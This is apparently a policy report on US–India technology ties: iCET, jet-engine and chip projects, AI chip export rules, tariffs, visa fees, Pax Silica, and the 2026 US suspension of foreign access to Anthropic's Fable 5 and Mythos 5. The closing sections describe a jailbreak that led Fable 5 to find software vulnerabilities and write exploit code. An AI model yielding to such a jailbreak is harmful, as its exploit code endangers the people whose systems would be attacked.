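President Biden and Prime Minister Modi announced the Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET) in May 2022, and its first meeting took place in Washington on 31 January 2023. Their national security advisers, Jake Sullivan and Ajit Doval, ran it. Several departments can hold up a sensitive export, and an adviser who works directly for the president or prime minister can press them to settle their differences.

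The White House's *United States and India Elevate Strategic Partnership* (2023) lists the American participants as the heads of NASA and the National Science Foundation and officials from the State, Commerce and Defense departments. The Indian participants included the heads of the country's space and defence research agencies and its top telecoms official. The two sides divided the work into defence, chips, space, telecoms, education and a broad research track that included AI. A separate Strategic Trade Dialogue followed in June, according to India's Ministry of External Affairs' *Bilateral Brief as on 09.10.2023* (2023).

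iCET's AI promises were modest, and it never offered India a frontier model or the means to make the chips that train one. The United States and India promised to fund joint research and work on common standards for trustworthy AI, and later that year they announced a $2 million grant programme for AI and quantum technology. The White House also promised to work with Congress to lower barriers to exporting high-performance computers and their source code to India. It offered chip partnerships in packaging and older manufacturing processes ("mature technology nodes").

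### What happened to the main projects?

| Project | Promise | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GE F414 jet engine | Joint production in India | Technical terms agreed, no known contract |
| INDUS-X | Links between defence startups | Small prizes, and a successor announced in 2025 |
| MQ-9B drones | 31 drones for India | Ordered in October 2024, with deliveries due from 2029 |
| Micron plant | A $2.75 billion plant to package and test chips | Open |
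| National-security chip factory | Chips for military sensors, radios and power systems | Apparently not yet in production |
| Astronaut flight | A joint mission to the space station in 2024 | Flown in June 2025 |

Micron's plant at Sanand is the clearest success, but India paid for most of it. The White House's *Republic of India Official State Visit to the United States* (2023) put Micron's own investment at more than $800 million, or about 30% of the total. India's central government covered half the cost and the state of Gujarat another 20%. Micron makes the memory chips themselves elsewhere, which keeps its most valuable secrets out of India.

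The drone sale needed no large transfer of know-how either. India agreed to pay about $3.5 billion for finished aircraft and a maintenance centre. The contract still came 16 months after the announcement, partly because an American senator held up the sale over an alleged Indian plot to kill a Sikh activist in New York.

The United States promised to train Indian astronauts. The joint flight, which the White House had planned for 2024, took place only about a year late. The same announcement included India's approval of $318 million for a gravitational-wave observatory, which is unlikely to start operating before 2030.

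INDUS-X grew out of the "innovation bridge" that the two governments proposed at the first iCET meeting. The Pentagon's innovation unit and its Indian counterpart set startups problems, such as communicating underwater, and gave the winners money and introductions to military buyers. In the first rounds, they divided a little over $1 million among about ten companies. That is enough to test an idea but not to buy equipment at scale, and there has been little public sign of large orders since. In February 2025, the two governments announced a successor called INDUS Innovation.

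Biden and Modi announced the national-security chip factory in September 2024, with two Indian startups and the US Space Force as partners. It would make infrared sensors, as well as chips from gallium nitride and silicon carbide, materials that withstand high power and heat. The chips are useful in radars and electric vehicles, but they aren't used to train AI models.

### Why is there still no jet-engine contract?

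The F414 is the most useful of these cases because India wanted the know-how as well as the engine. India planned to use the F414 in the Tejas Mk-2, its next light fighter, and in early versions of a stealth fighter called the AMCA.

The US government moved quickly at first. In January 2023 it promised a fast review of GE's application, and in June GE signed a memorandum with Hindustan Aeronautics Limited (HAL), India's state-owned aircraft maker. GE was still seeking an export licence then, according to Janes' *US, India agree on F414 engine co-production*. Congress let the plan go ahead later that year. A GE executive, quoted by GE Aerospace, said the company had been asked to "push the limit in terms of technology transfer".

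The companies then spent almost three years on the details. In February 2025, HAL sent a team to Boston to discuss transferring 80% of the technology, according to Kadidal's *Aero India 2025* (2025). Later that year, The Wire's *India's Fighter Engine Gamble* reported that the talks had stalled over price and the scope of the transfer. Officials at the time expected a deal within three months. In April 2026, the companies announced an agreement, but only on "technical matters", according to The Tribune's *GE Aerospace, HAL make significant progress regarding co-production of F414 jet engines*.

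The 80% figure leaves out much of what makes a fighter engine hard to build. The Wire's *The F414 Row Is the Price of India's Long Failure* predicts that GE will keep the methods for making the turbine blades, their heat-resistant coatings and the combustor, where the fuel burns. Each blade is a single crystal of metal, which helps it survive extreme heat without slowly stretching. GE would also keep control of the digital system that runs the engine. HAL could then build F414s for decades without learning how to design a better engine, and it would need GE's help for major upgrades.

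Price became the next obstacle. Unnamed industry officials told The Wire that the price of each engine had risen from Rs 70–80 crore (about $8 million) to over Rs 200 crore ($21 million), and that GE wanted India to spend about $800 million on a production line. The size of the increase is uncertain because The Wire's *How Continued Dependence on Imported Engines Undermines India's Quest* valued the original deal at roughly $2 billion for 99 engines, or about $20 million each, which is close to the reported new price. That valuation may include tooling and technology fees.

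The reports also disagree about which engines the new price covers. Rana (2026), in *Tejas Mk1A hits fresh hurdle as one GE engine fails acceptance parameters*, says GE asked for roughly triple the price for the AMCA prototype engines. The Week's *'Engine trouble' for India's fifth-generation AMCA fighter jet programme?* (2026) also links the increase to the AMCA. The prototypes need only about 15 engines, and a manufacturer can reasonably charge more for a small batch. It would be much more worrying for India if GE wanted the same price for the main order.

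India's own schedule for the Tejas Mk-2 has weakened its negotiating position. In its *4QFY26 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), Hindustan Aeronautics Limited (HAL) said it expected to roll out the first aircraft by March 2027 and to receive an order about two years after the call. GE is therefore negotiating over an engine factory for an aircraft that has not flown and that the air force has not ordered. However, HAL plans to build F414 facilities as part of a Rs 12,000 crore ($1.3 billion) investment programme that runs to 2030.

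Buying finished engines from GE has been slow too. In 2021 HAL ordered 99 F404s, an older and less powerful engine, for the current Tejas, but it did not receive the first until March 2025. HAL blames faulty castings and other supply problems at GE, and Rana reports that HAL has claimed damages for the delay. Hindustan Times' *GE Aerospace to deliver 5 more engines for LCA Mk-1A* (2026) reports that deliveries should reach 20 this year. India still ordered another 113 F404s in November 2025 because it had no substitute ready.

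India is now looking to suppliers other than GE for the more powerful engine it wants in later AMCAs. *Rolls-Royce, Safran vie for India’s next-generation fighter engine* (Pasricha, 2026) reports that France's Safran has offered a "complete transfer of technologies" and Britain's Rolls-Royce has offered Indian ownership of the intellectual property. These are only offers, much as the F414 deal was in 2023. They give India some leverage over GE, but less than they seem to, because changing engines would mean redesigning the aircraft that India has already planned around the F414.

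### What changed under TRUST?

Sullivan visited New Delhi on 6 January 2025, and the White House's *The United States and India Committed to Strengthening Strategic Technology Partnership* (2025) credited iCET with significant progress. The Biden administration left office two weeks later. On 13 February, President Trump and Modi replaced iCET with TRUST (Transforming the Relationship Utilizing Strategic Technology). It covered most of the same subjects, including defence, AI, chips, quantum technology and space, but gave more attention to private investment.

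The main AI promise in TRUST was a "roadmap" for building American AI infrastructure in India, which companies from both countries were to produce by the end of 2025. It would list the obstacles to financing, building, powering and connecting large data centres, and set milestones for removing them. The two governments also promised to cooperate on India's access to AI chips while protecting the technology.

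Neither the governments nor the companies appear to have published the roadmap by the deadline. They may have done some of the work privately, but investors can't hold either government to milestones in an unpublished plan. Google, Microsoft and Amazon still announced large Indian investments in late 2025, which suggests that the roadmap was not essential to getting data centres built.

The change also weakened the office that had made iCET work. Trump removed his national security adviser in May 2025 and gave the job to Marco Rubio, who was already secretary of state. He also cut the National Security Council's staff. Doval remained in his post in India, but he no longer had an American counterpart whose main job was to push departments toward a decision.

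### How many chips could India have bought under the January 2025 rule?

A week after Sullivan's visit, the US Commerce Department announced a worldwide limit on AI chip exports, usually called the AI diffusion rule. It put 18 close partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, in the top tier, which had almost no limit on chips. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes were in the bottom tier and could buy almost none. India was in the middle tier with most of the world.

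This was a setback for India, which already had some of the easiest terms for buying other sensitive American exports. But the rule also put Poland and Portugal, both NATO members, in the same tier, so India's placement was not simply a judgement on its nonalignment or its Russian arms.

The rule gave each middle-tier country 790 million units of total processing performance for 2025 to 2027, so India could have bought the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100s in three years. There were several ways to get more:

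| Route | Limit, in H100 equivalents | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary national cap | 50,000 over three years | A licence |
| Higher national cap | 100,000 over three years | An agreement with Washington on security and export controls |
| Small orders | About 1,700 per buyer each year, outside the cap | Notice to the US government |
| Approved local operator | Up to about 320,000 per company by the end of 2027, outside the cap | Strict security and American approval |
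| Approved American cloud company | 7% of the company's worldwide AI compute, outside the cap | Strict security and American approval |

The ordinary cap would have covered the IndiaAI Mission's 38,000 chips, but adding Yotta's planned cluster could have brought the total to the equivalent of 78,000 to 98,000 H100s. India would then have needed the higher cap, or Yotta would have needed approval as a local operator.

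The ordinary cap of 50,000 H100s was low for frontier AI. Even if India had put all of them into one machine, that machine would have taken almost eight months to reach the training threshold in Forethought's plan.

The 7% limit could have mattered even more for American companies' data centres in India. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling, so a 1-gigawatt site could hold roughly 700,000 of them. To fill such a site with AI chips under the limit, a company would have needed to own the equivalent of 10 million H100s worldwide, about two-thirds of Epoch AI's estimate of the world total at the end of 2025. Google could still have built at Visakhapatnam, but with fewer AI chips or over a longer period.

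The rule would also have required a licence to send India the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An American company could have served Indian users from abroad, but it would have needed a licence to give an Indian partner the weights of its best model.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with these limits, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it. One of its reasons was that the rule harmed relations with dozens of countries by placing them in a second tier. India regained easier access without negotiating for it, so Washington could withdraw that access again without breaking any promise to India.

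### Why did some projects move while others stalled?

American licensing explains less of the delay than Indian complaints might suggest. Washington approved the general plan for the F414 engine within months, and Congress held up the drone sale but did not block it. The Wire reports that export controls still restrict some of the engine know-how. But even a full licence would only allow GE to share its methods, without requiring it to do so or setting the price.

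GE's reluctance is understandable, because teaching a competitor to make its engines would put future sales at risk. Micron and the drone's maker, General Atomics, did not have to decide whether to take that risk. India's procurement system made GE's decision harder, since the company could not count on an order large enough to make up for the lost secrets. Changes of administration did the most damage to projects that depended on officials rather than a contract, such as iCET's AI work and the diffusion rule.

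A frontier AI company would have at least as much reason as GE to withhold its key technology. It could sell India access to a model or build a data centre there while keeping the weights and training methods to itself. A government-owned project, like the one Forethought proposes, would remove some of this commercial reluctance, but the United States would have a majority of the votes and could still refuse to share the most valuable knowledge.

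Delay would also hurt India more with AI models than with jet engines, because models go out of date much faster. A deal would have to cover each new model as it appeared and set deadlines for delivery.

India could also ask for penalties, like the damages HAL is claiming over late F404 engines. These might stop a company from serving Indian customers last. They would be less useful if Washington ordered the company to cut India off, because commercial contracts usually excuse a supplier whose government forbids delivery. To protect against that, India would need a promise from the US government.

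## Did the partnership survive the tariff and visa disputes of 2025?

The partnership between India and the United States survived. In 2025 President Trump raised tariffs on many Indian goods to 50% and ordered a $100,000 fee for many new work visas, yet military exercises, arms orders and data-centre investment continued. The trade talks and the leaders' relationship suffered most. As of 6 December 2026, the two governments had not signed the trade agreement they had outlined ten months earlier.

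### How did the tariff on Indian goods reach 50%?

Trump and Modi launched trade talks on 13 February 2025 and set a target of more than doubling trade, to $500 billion a year by 2030. On 2 April Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on most of the world, based largely on America's trade deficit with each country. India's rate was 26%, although Izuyama notes that its $41.5 billion trade surplus with the United States in 2024 was smaller than Japan's and only the eleventh largest. A week later Trump paused the national rates to allow negotiation and left a 10% tariff in place.

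The talks then stalled, partly because India would not open its farm and dairy markets. On 30 July Trump announced a 25% tariff on Indian goods, which took effect on 7 August. On 6 August he added another 25% because India was buying Russian oil, and the combined 50% rate began on 27 August. Medicines and smartphones were exempt, but the full rate applied to clothes, jewellery and frozen shrimp.

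Russia supplied about 2% of India's imported crude before it invaded Ukraine in 2022 and more than a third by 2025. Indian refiners bought the oil because it was cheap, while Trump argued that the money helped Russia pay for the war. Indian officials called the tariff unfair, since Europe and the United States still bought some Russian goods. China bought more Russian oil than India did, but Trump imposed no similar penalty on it. This was probably partly because China could retaliate by withholding rare earths, metals that American factories need.

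Izuyama attributes the rift to the Trump administration's refusal to tolerate India's strategic autonomy, which earlier administrations had overlooked. In July 2025, for example, Trump threatened an extra 10% tariff on BRICS members after the group criticised unilateral tariffs. This explanation fits the oil tariff better than the original 26% tariff, because in that first round Trump also announced tariffs on allies, including 24% for Japan and 20% for the European Union.

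### Why did they quarrel over Pakistan?

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. On 10 May Trump announced a ceasefire and credited American mediation. He later claimed many times that he had stopped the fighting by threatening to cut off trade.

India replied that Indian and Pakistani military commanders had agreed to the ceasefire directly. American officials had telephoned both governments, so the dispute was mostly over whether that counted as mediation. India has long refused outside mediation over Kashmir, and it would have been hard for Modi to tell Indian voters that a foreign president had made him stop fighting. According to India's foreign secretary, Modi told Trump in June that India and the United States had not discussed mediation or a trade deal during the fighting. The next day, Trump hosted Pakistan's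 army chief for lunch at the White House.

Some Indian commentators believe Trump raised the tariffs because Modi would not give him credit. Nobody outside the White House can confirm this, and the unresolved dispute over farm goods would have been enough to stall the talks.

### Who pays the H-1B fee?

American employers pay the $100,000 H-1B visa fee, but it mostly affects Indians. The visa lets skilled foreigners work in the United States for three to six years. Most new visas come under an annual quota of 65,000, with another 20,000 for people with advanced degrees. Rao (2026), in *US appeals court blocks Trump's bid to revive $100,000 H-1B visa fee*, notes that Indians hold most H-1B visas, and they have received about 70% of approvals in recent years.

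On 19 September 2025 Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for each new H-1B worker they hired from abroad, up from a typical $2,000 to $5,000. The fee does not apply to foreigners already in the United States on student visas, who make up a large share of new H-1B workers (Raymond 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). It also does not apply to renewals.

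Few employers have paid the fee. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) acknowledges that H-1B petitions for workers who would collect their visas abroad fell by more than 90%, according to a letter from the US Chamber of Commerce (Shen (2026), in *Comment to DHS's NPRM Imposing Fee of $103,265*). The fee therefore worked almost as a ban on hiring engineers directly from India, though it did not apply to most Indians already in the United States.

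A federal judge in Washington upheld the H-1B visa fee in December 2025. On 8 June 2026 a judge in Boston, ruling in a case brought by 20 states, struck it down as a tax that Congress had never authorised. In July an appeals court refused to suspend the Boston ruling. Trump nevertheless extended the order imposing the fee until 21 September 2027, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026). He also ordered closer scrutiny of employers accused of laying off Americans while using the programme.

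DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposes a broader fee under a different law. It would charge $103,265 for every petition under the annual quota, including those for people with advanced American degrees. The fee would apply to Indian graduates of American universities, who were exempt from the first one, unless they worked for an employer outside the quota, such as a university.

The new fee would come to about $34,000 a year over a three-year visa. That would add about a third to the cost of an engineer on $100,000, but only about 3% to the cost of a researcher on $1 million. Frontier AI laboratories could easily afford it for their best recruits. It would do more harm to startups, and to Indian students who might not come to the United States if they doubted anyone would hire them afterwards.

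### What did the February 2026 framework settle?

On 6 February 2026 the two governments published a framework for an interim trade agreement. The United States would cut its reciprocal tariff on Indian goods from 25% to 18%. India would cut or remove its tariffs on all American industrial goods and some farm products, according to IANS's *White House lists India among trade deals 'secured' by Trump* (2026). The United States would also drop the reciprocal tariff on generic medicines, gems and aircraft parts once the two governments concluded the agreement. Both governments also promised to increase trade in GPUs and other data-centre equipment, but set no quantity.

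Trump removed the separate 25% oil tariff at the same time. In his order, he stated that India had committed to stop importing Russian oil and directed American officials to watch for new purchases. India never publicly confirmed such a commitment. Much as in the nuclear deal, the ambiguity let each government give its own public a different account.

The framework lost its legal basis two weeks later, on 20 February, when the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law Trump had used did not let a president impose tariffs. The ruling removed the reduced 18% rate India had negotiated and would have ended the oil tariff too.

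Trump began to rebuild the tariffs under other laws, first with a temporary worldwide tariff. His administration then used Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs after an investigation into unfair foreign practices. After investigating forced labour, it put an extra 10% tariff on Indian goods and 12.5% on those of several other countries, as Business Standard's *India-US deal may be inked after Washington settles its tariff framework* (2026) reports.

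India may face a larger tariff. On 25 November the US Trade Representative determined that 14 economies, including India, were harming American commerce through excess manufacturing capacity (USTR (2026)). He proposed a 25% tariff on India, or 17% if it signs a trade agreement. *U.S. tariff lever to push trade talks* (Dey (2026)) lists the evidence against India, including factories that can make 154 gigawatts of solar panels a year for a home market of 53 gigawatts. India's commerce ministry denied that India has structural excess capacity in any sector, according to Xinhua's *India rejects U.S. trade representative's structural excess capacity claims* (2026).

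Some exporters and economists quoted by Dey call the proposal a pressure tactic, and the rates support that view. The Hitavada's *US proposes 25% tariffs on India* (2026) cites an American official who said the new tariff would not be added to the forced-labour one. India's extra tariff would therefore rise from 10% now to 17% if it signed and 25% if it refused. Signing would mainly spare India most of an increase that Washington itself has proposed. The Trade Representative will take written comments until 5 January and hold hearings from 25 January, so the rates could still change.

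India cares most about facing lower US tariffs than its competitors. Its commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, explained this in Times of Oman's *India-US trade deal finalised multiple times but changing US policies delayed progress* (2026), naming Bangladesh, Vietnam, Indonesia and Malaysia as competitors. A 17% tariff on India would be lower than the 20% Vietnam would face even with a deal, but higher than the 15% for the European Union, Japan and South Korea, which includes ordinary import duties.

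### Why is the agreement still unsigned?

Officials have been calling the agreement nearly finished since at least June 2026, when the American ambassador said only the "last 1%" remained (India TV News' *Sergio Gor claims India-US trade deal nearing finish line* (2026)). In October Goyal called the first part "finalised", but he also had to explain why India's finance minister had said the talks had reached a plateau (Free Press Journal's *India-US Trade Deal Broadly Finalised* (2026)). At the start of November the White House included India in a list of trade agreements Trump had "secured".

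American negotiators were in New Delhi from 30 November to 2 December. On 6 December Goyal said the two sides would "soon finalise a good first tranche", according to IANS's *India, US poised to finalise first tranche of bilateral trade pact* (2026). An Indian official had earlier mentioned a target of March 2027, the end of the financial year (The New Indian Express, *India, US agree on preferential market access*, 2026).

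Goyal blames Washington for the delay and says India had to redraft the agreement each time American tariff law changed. This is largely fair, but India is also choosing to wait, because it can't tell whether it has an advantage until it knows what tariffs its competitors will pay. The Democrats' sweeping victory in November's midterm elections gives India another reason to wait. Business Standard expects the new Congress to scrutinise Trump's tariffs more closely, though not to end American protectionism soon.

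### What stopped, what slowed and what continued?

| Area | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trade talks | American negotiators called off a visit in August 2025 and returned in September | Slowed |
| Exports to the United States | Down from $8.8 billion in May 2025 to $5.5 billion in September | Fell, then recovered |
| Russian oil | Imports down by roughly a third around the end of 2025 | Slowed |
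| H-1B hiring from abroad | Petitions down by more than 90% | Nearly stopped |
| Leaders' meetings | Trump and Modi did not meet again in 2025 after February | Stopped for the year |
| Defence | Exercises, engine orders and a new ten-year framework | Continued |
| Technology | A joint satellite and large data-centre investments, but no AI roadmap | Mostly continued |

The fall in exports between May and September 2025 overstates the effect of the 50% tariff, because American importers had rushed to buy goods earlier in the year. Indian exporters of clothes and shrimp still lost orders, while smartphone exports kept growing.

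Trade has grown since then. India exported $59.52 billion of goods to the United States between April and October 2026, 14.48% more than a year earlier, according to the Times of Oman. Its imports from the United States rose by 27.63% to $38.51 billion. These growth rates imply that India's surplus shrank only slightly, from about $21.8 billion to $21.0 billion. Washington therefore achieved little of the rebalancing it wanted, although American companies sold much more to India without a signed agreement.

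The oil tariff had little immediate effect on Indian refiners. Their purchases fell sharply only after October 2025, when the United States imposed sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil companies. A tariff on clothes costs refiners nothing, but dealing with a sanctioned company could cut them off from American banks. A coalition that wanted to stop Indian companies from reselling its AI technology to Russia would probably do better to threaten those companies' own access to it than to threaten India's exports in general.

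The United States also relaxed its position in March 2026, after war with Iran had disrupted oil shipments from the Gulf. The Treasury gave Indian refiners a temporary waiver to buy Russian oil that was already at sea. Only a month earlier, Trump had justified removing the tariff by citing India's commitment to stop buying Russian oil.

Military cooperation hardly paused. Indian and American soldiers trained together in Alaska in September 2025, days after the 50% tariff took effect. Indian officials denied press reports that India had shelved plans to buy American arms. India signed the new defence framework in October and ordered more jet engines from GE in November, though it had little choice about the engines.

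Technology projects that had funding and contracts also went ahead. India launched NISAR, a radar satellite it built with NASA, on the day Trump announced the 25% tariff. In October, Google announced its data centre in Visakhapatnam. But the two governments missed the deadline for their AI infrastructure roadmap, and India did not join Pax Silica until two weeks after they published the trade framework.

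### Did India turn toward Europe and China?

India finished negotiating a trade agreement with the European Union on 27 January 2026, ten days before it published the American framework. The EU buys nearly as many Indian goods as the United States does, so the agreement could make up for some lost sales. The two sides had revived their talks in 2022, before the tariff dispute, though the dispute may have hurried the negotiators.

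The European agreement is also unsigned. In October Goyal expected to sign it in December and bring it into force by February or March (Sahoo, 2026, *First Phase of India-US Trade Pact Finalised, Legal Drafting Underway*). By late November he was predicting March or April (The New Indian Express, 2026, *India-US trade deal nearing completion, says Piyush Goyal*). India is also negotiating with Canada, which Modi was due to visit in mid-December. None of these partners can replace the United States as a supplier of frontier AI.

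India's thaw with China also began before the tariffs. In October 2024 the two countries agreed on patrols along their disputed border. Modi visited China on 31 August 2025, his first trip there in seven years, and appeared with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin at a regional summit. Direct flights resumed in October 2025 after a five-year gap.

Modi met Xi in China four days after the 50% US tariff began, so many people saw the visit as a message to Washington. But India and China still each keep tens of thousands of troops near their border, and China is Pakistan's main arms supplier. India can use better relations with Beijing to reduce its risks, but it can't easily rely on China for defence or AI.

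### Did the institutions hold?

An optimist can point out that officials, soldiers and companies kept working together while their leaders quarrelled. The defence agreements gave the two militaries reasons to cooperate that did not depend on Trump and Modi getting along. American courts also struck down the reciprocal tariffs and the visa fee, so a president's power to punish a partner has limits.

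A pessimist can answer that Washington used India's dependence on the American market to try to change its oil purchases, and is now using it again to get a trade agreement signed. The court rulings did not end the pressure, because the administration turned to other laws. The visa fee is weaker evidence of coercion, since it covered workers from every country and Trump presented it as protection for American workers. But it showed how quickly a decision made for domestic reasons could close a route that many Indian engineers relied on.

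During the worst months of 2025, Washington did not threaten to withhold AI chips, jet-engine parts or military intelligence from India, so the pessimists go too far if they claim that it will use any dependence as pressure. It may have held back partly because cutting these off would also have hurt American companies and weakened India against China. A tariff was easier for Trump to use because he could impose it in a day and it would raise revenue.

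Access to an AI model is just as easy to withdraw, so India would have good reason to ask an AGI coalition for a remedy as well as a promise of access. The remedy in the trade framework lets India change its own concessions if Washington raises tariffs beyond the agreed level. A similar clause in an AGI treaty might let India reopen its market to Chinese models if Washington withheld American ones.

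## What did India join in Pax Silica, and can it count on American models?

India joined Pax Silica through a short, non-binding statement of intent that gives it no right to chips, models or votes. Sixteen weeks later, the US government barred all foreigners from Anthropic's two most powerful models. According to an Indian official, American officials have since told India that they won't cut off access once they have given it, but they could keep that promise and still deny India every new model.

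### Why was India missing at the launch?

The State Department launched Pax Silica in Washington on 12 December 2025 to reduce its partners' dependence on China for the minerals, energy, chips and networks behind AI. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* notes that India and Brazil were absent. *Pax Silica*, an analysis by Spain's Elcano Royal Institute, describes shock in India, which had already signed technology agreements with the United States, Japan and Australia. It explains that Washington wanted countries at the technological frontier of some critical stage of the chip supply chain, and India had no such capability.

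This can't be the whole explanation, because India joined ten weeks later with much the same chip industry. Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) says India contributes engineering talent and a growing capacity to process minerals, but it already had both in December. Relations with Washington had improved in the meantime. The American ambassador, Sergio Gor, announced in January that India would be invited, and the two governments published their trade framework two weeks before India signed. Roy (2026), in *India joins U.S. 'Pax Silica' semiconductor alliance easing tariff and energy tensions*, describes India's entry as a sign of warmer ties after the dispute over Russian oil.

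The Netherlands was able to wait longer before joining because Washington courted it for its chip-making machines, and India has nothing comparable to withhold. The Elcano analysis counts the Netherlands as a founding member, but the Atlantic Council describes it as a partner that had declined to sign despite repeated American requests. It joined in June 2026.

### What does the Pax Silica Declaration commit India to?

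The *Pax Silica Declaration* is under 500 words and commits India to very little. The signatories "affirm", "recognize", "encourage" and "intend", but don't promise any specific action. The text creates no council, votes, budget or procedure for settling disputes. The Elcano Royal Institute calls the declaration a message about American priorities that adds no new policies.

The signatories of the Pax Silica declaration "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. This is the closest the declaration comes to guaranteeing access, but it commits them only to try, and the text doesn't define a trusted partner. Frontier models appear in a list of technologies on which the signatories encourage partnerships. Washington could refuse India a chip or a model without violating the declaration.

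The declaration's loose wording also suits India. The signatories recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies" on sensitive technology, so each country keeps its own rules. It names neither China nor Russia. The December version printed by NE Global includes a paragraph recalling President Trump's call for "enduring economic alliances", which a copy on a Lithuanian government website omits. Even with that paragraph, the declaration would not make India an ally.

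The Atlantic Council reports that the US government will offer Pax Silica members a "concierge" service for buying American AI products. This could save an Indian ministry some time, but India was already a large customer. Indian companies that want to sell AI abroad may gain less, because foreign firms appear to be ineligible for the American programme that exports complete packages of AI technology. At the New Delhi summit in February, the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, announced an initiative to include companies from partner countries, but the Commerce Department's March guidance on the export programme didn't mention it.

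### What did the later declarations add?

India signed two more Pax Silica documents in 2026, and neither gave it an enforceable right to technology:

| Document | Participants | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration, signed by India on 20 February | 24 countries by late June, plus the EU and Taiwan | A promise to try to give trusted partners access |
| Joint Statement on AI Opportunity, 25 June | 35 countries and regions | Plans to expand access to compute and perhaps export AI technology together |
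| San Francisco Declaration, 15 November | Ten countries, including India | Shared definitions of what needs protection, and five proposed working groups |

The June statement came from the second Pax Silica summit, in Washington. Deccan Chronicle's *India Among 35 Nations In US-Led Push For Trusted Ai Supply Chains* (2026) lists India as a signatory. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reports that the signatories favoured light regulation, joint research and easier flows of venture capital. They also agreed to expand access to AI compute, but that summary gives no quantity of chips. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs Pax Silica, told the summit that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". At the time, the US government was still barring the summit's foreign attendees from using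 Fable 5.

The November declaration has fewer signatories. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), which draws on a State Department release, names eight countries besides India and the United States: Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* reports that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week. On 3 December, Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) still listed only the original ten, but its dateline was 17 November, so it doesn't show whether the Europeans signed.

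The ten governments agreed to protect sensitive technologies and the ports, power grids and communications that AI supply chains need. The proposed working groups would cover innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) describes the declaration as political cooperation without the legal obligations of a treaty. Makhana Mornings' *India’s new AI supply-chain declaration reaches beyond the chip* (2026) adds that the declaration gives India no investment and no automatic access to controlled technology.

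The declaration would probably not have stopped Shreya Life Sciences from sending AI servers to Russia in 2024. The signatories call for stronger enforcement of their national policies, but Indian law allowed those exports. They also want to keep technology from "hostile actors", but Delhi, unlike Washington, would not describe Russia that way. India did join the other signatories in calling themselves "aligned partners", a phrase its diplomats usually avoid, but it seems less willing to accept the duties of alignment.

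The declarations have little money behind them so far. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. Even the full amount would be about an eighth of what Indian governments contributed to a single Micron chip-packaging plant.

### How did India lose access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5?

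Anthropic released two versions of the same model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters that blocked requests resembling cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the American law firm Greenberg Traurig,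 calls this the first known use of US export controls to regulate a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

An Indian engineer in Seattle was therefore in the same position as one in Bengaluru. Greenberg Traurig also warned companies that foreign employees could reach a restricted model indirectly, through internal tools that sent requests to it. An American bank with an engineering centre in Hyderabad might have had to rebuild such tools to keep its Indian staff from using the model.

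The immediate damage was limited, because Anthropic's older models kept working and few businesses could have depended on a model released three days earlier. A similar order against a model that had been on sale for a year would be much more disruptive. Tata Consultancy Services, for example, has agreed to give 50,000 of its employees access to Anthropic's models and to use the models in products for banks and hospitals.

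### Did the government have a good reason?

The government's letter did not explain the danger in detail. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in the company. They had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards. When they used it, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

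Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and revealed nothing special about the new model. In its tests, weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also reproduce the code for exploiting the one vulnerability. The company warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new frontier model releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

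The company had an interest in getting its product back on sale, but it also reported that government researchers had tested the safeguards and found them extremely strong. The best argument for the government is that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared an underlying model, so a way past all of Fable 5's safeguards would have given the public hacking abilities that Anthropic had reserved for a few trusted organisations. Officials could not be sure within three days that the Amazon report was harmless.

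But the order applied only to foreigners, and that argument supports withdrawing the model from everyone, since an American criminal could have used the jailbreak just as easily. The government probably chose this rule because export-control law, which governs transfers to foreigners, was the quickest tool it had. The order therefore affected India for reasons that had little to do with India or its friendship with Russia.

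### On what terms did access return?

On 26 June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reports. The Pax Silica signatories had used the same phrase when they promised to try to provide access, but here it meant a set of American organisations. The government lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

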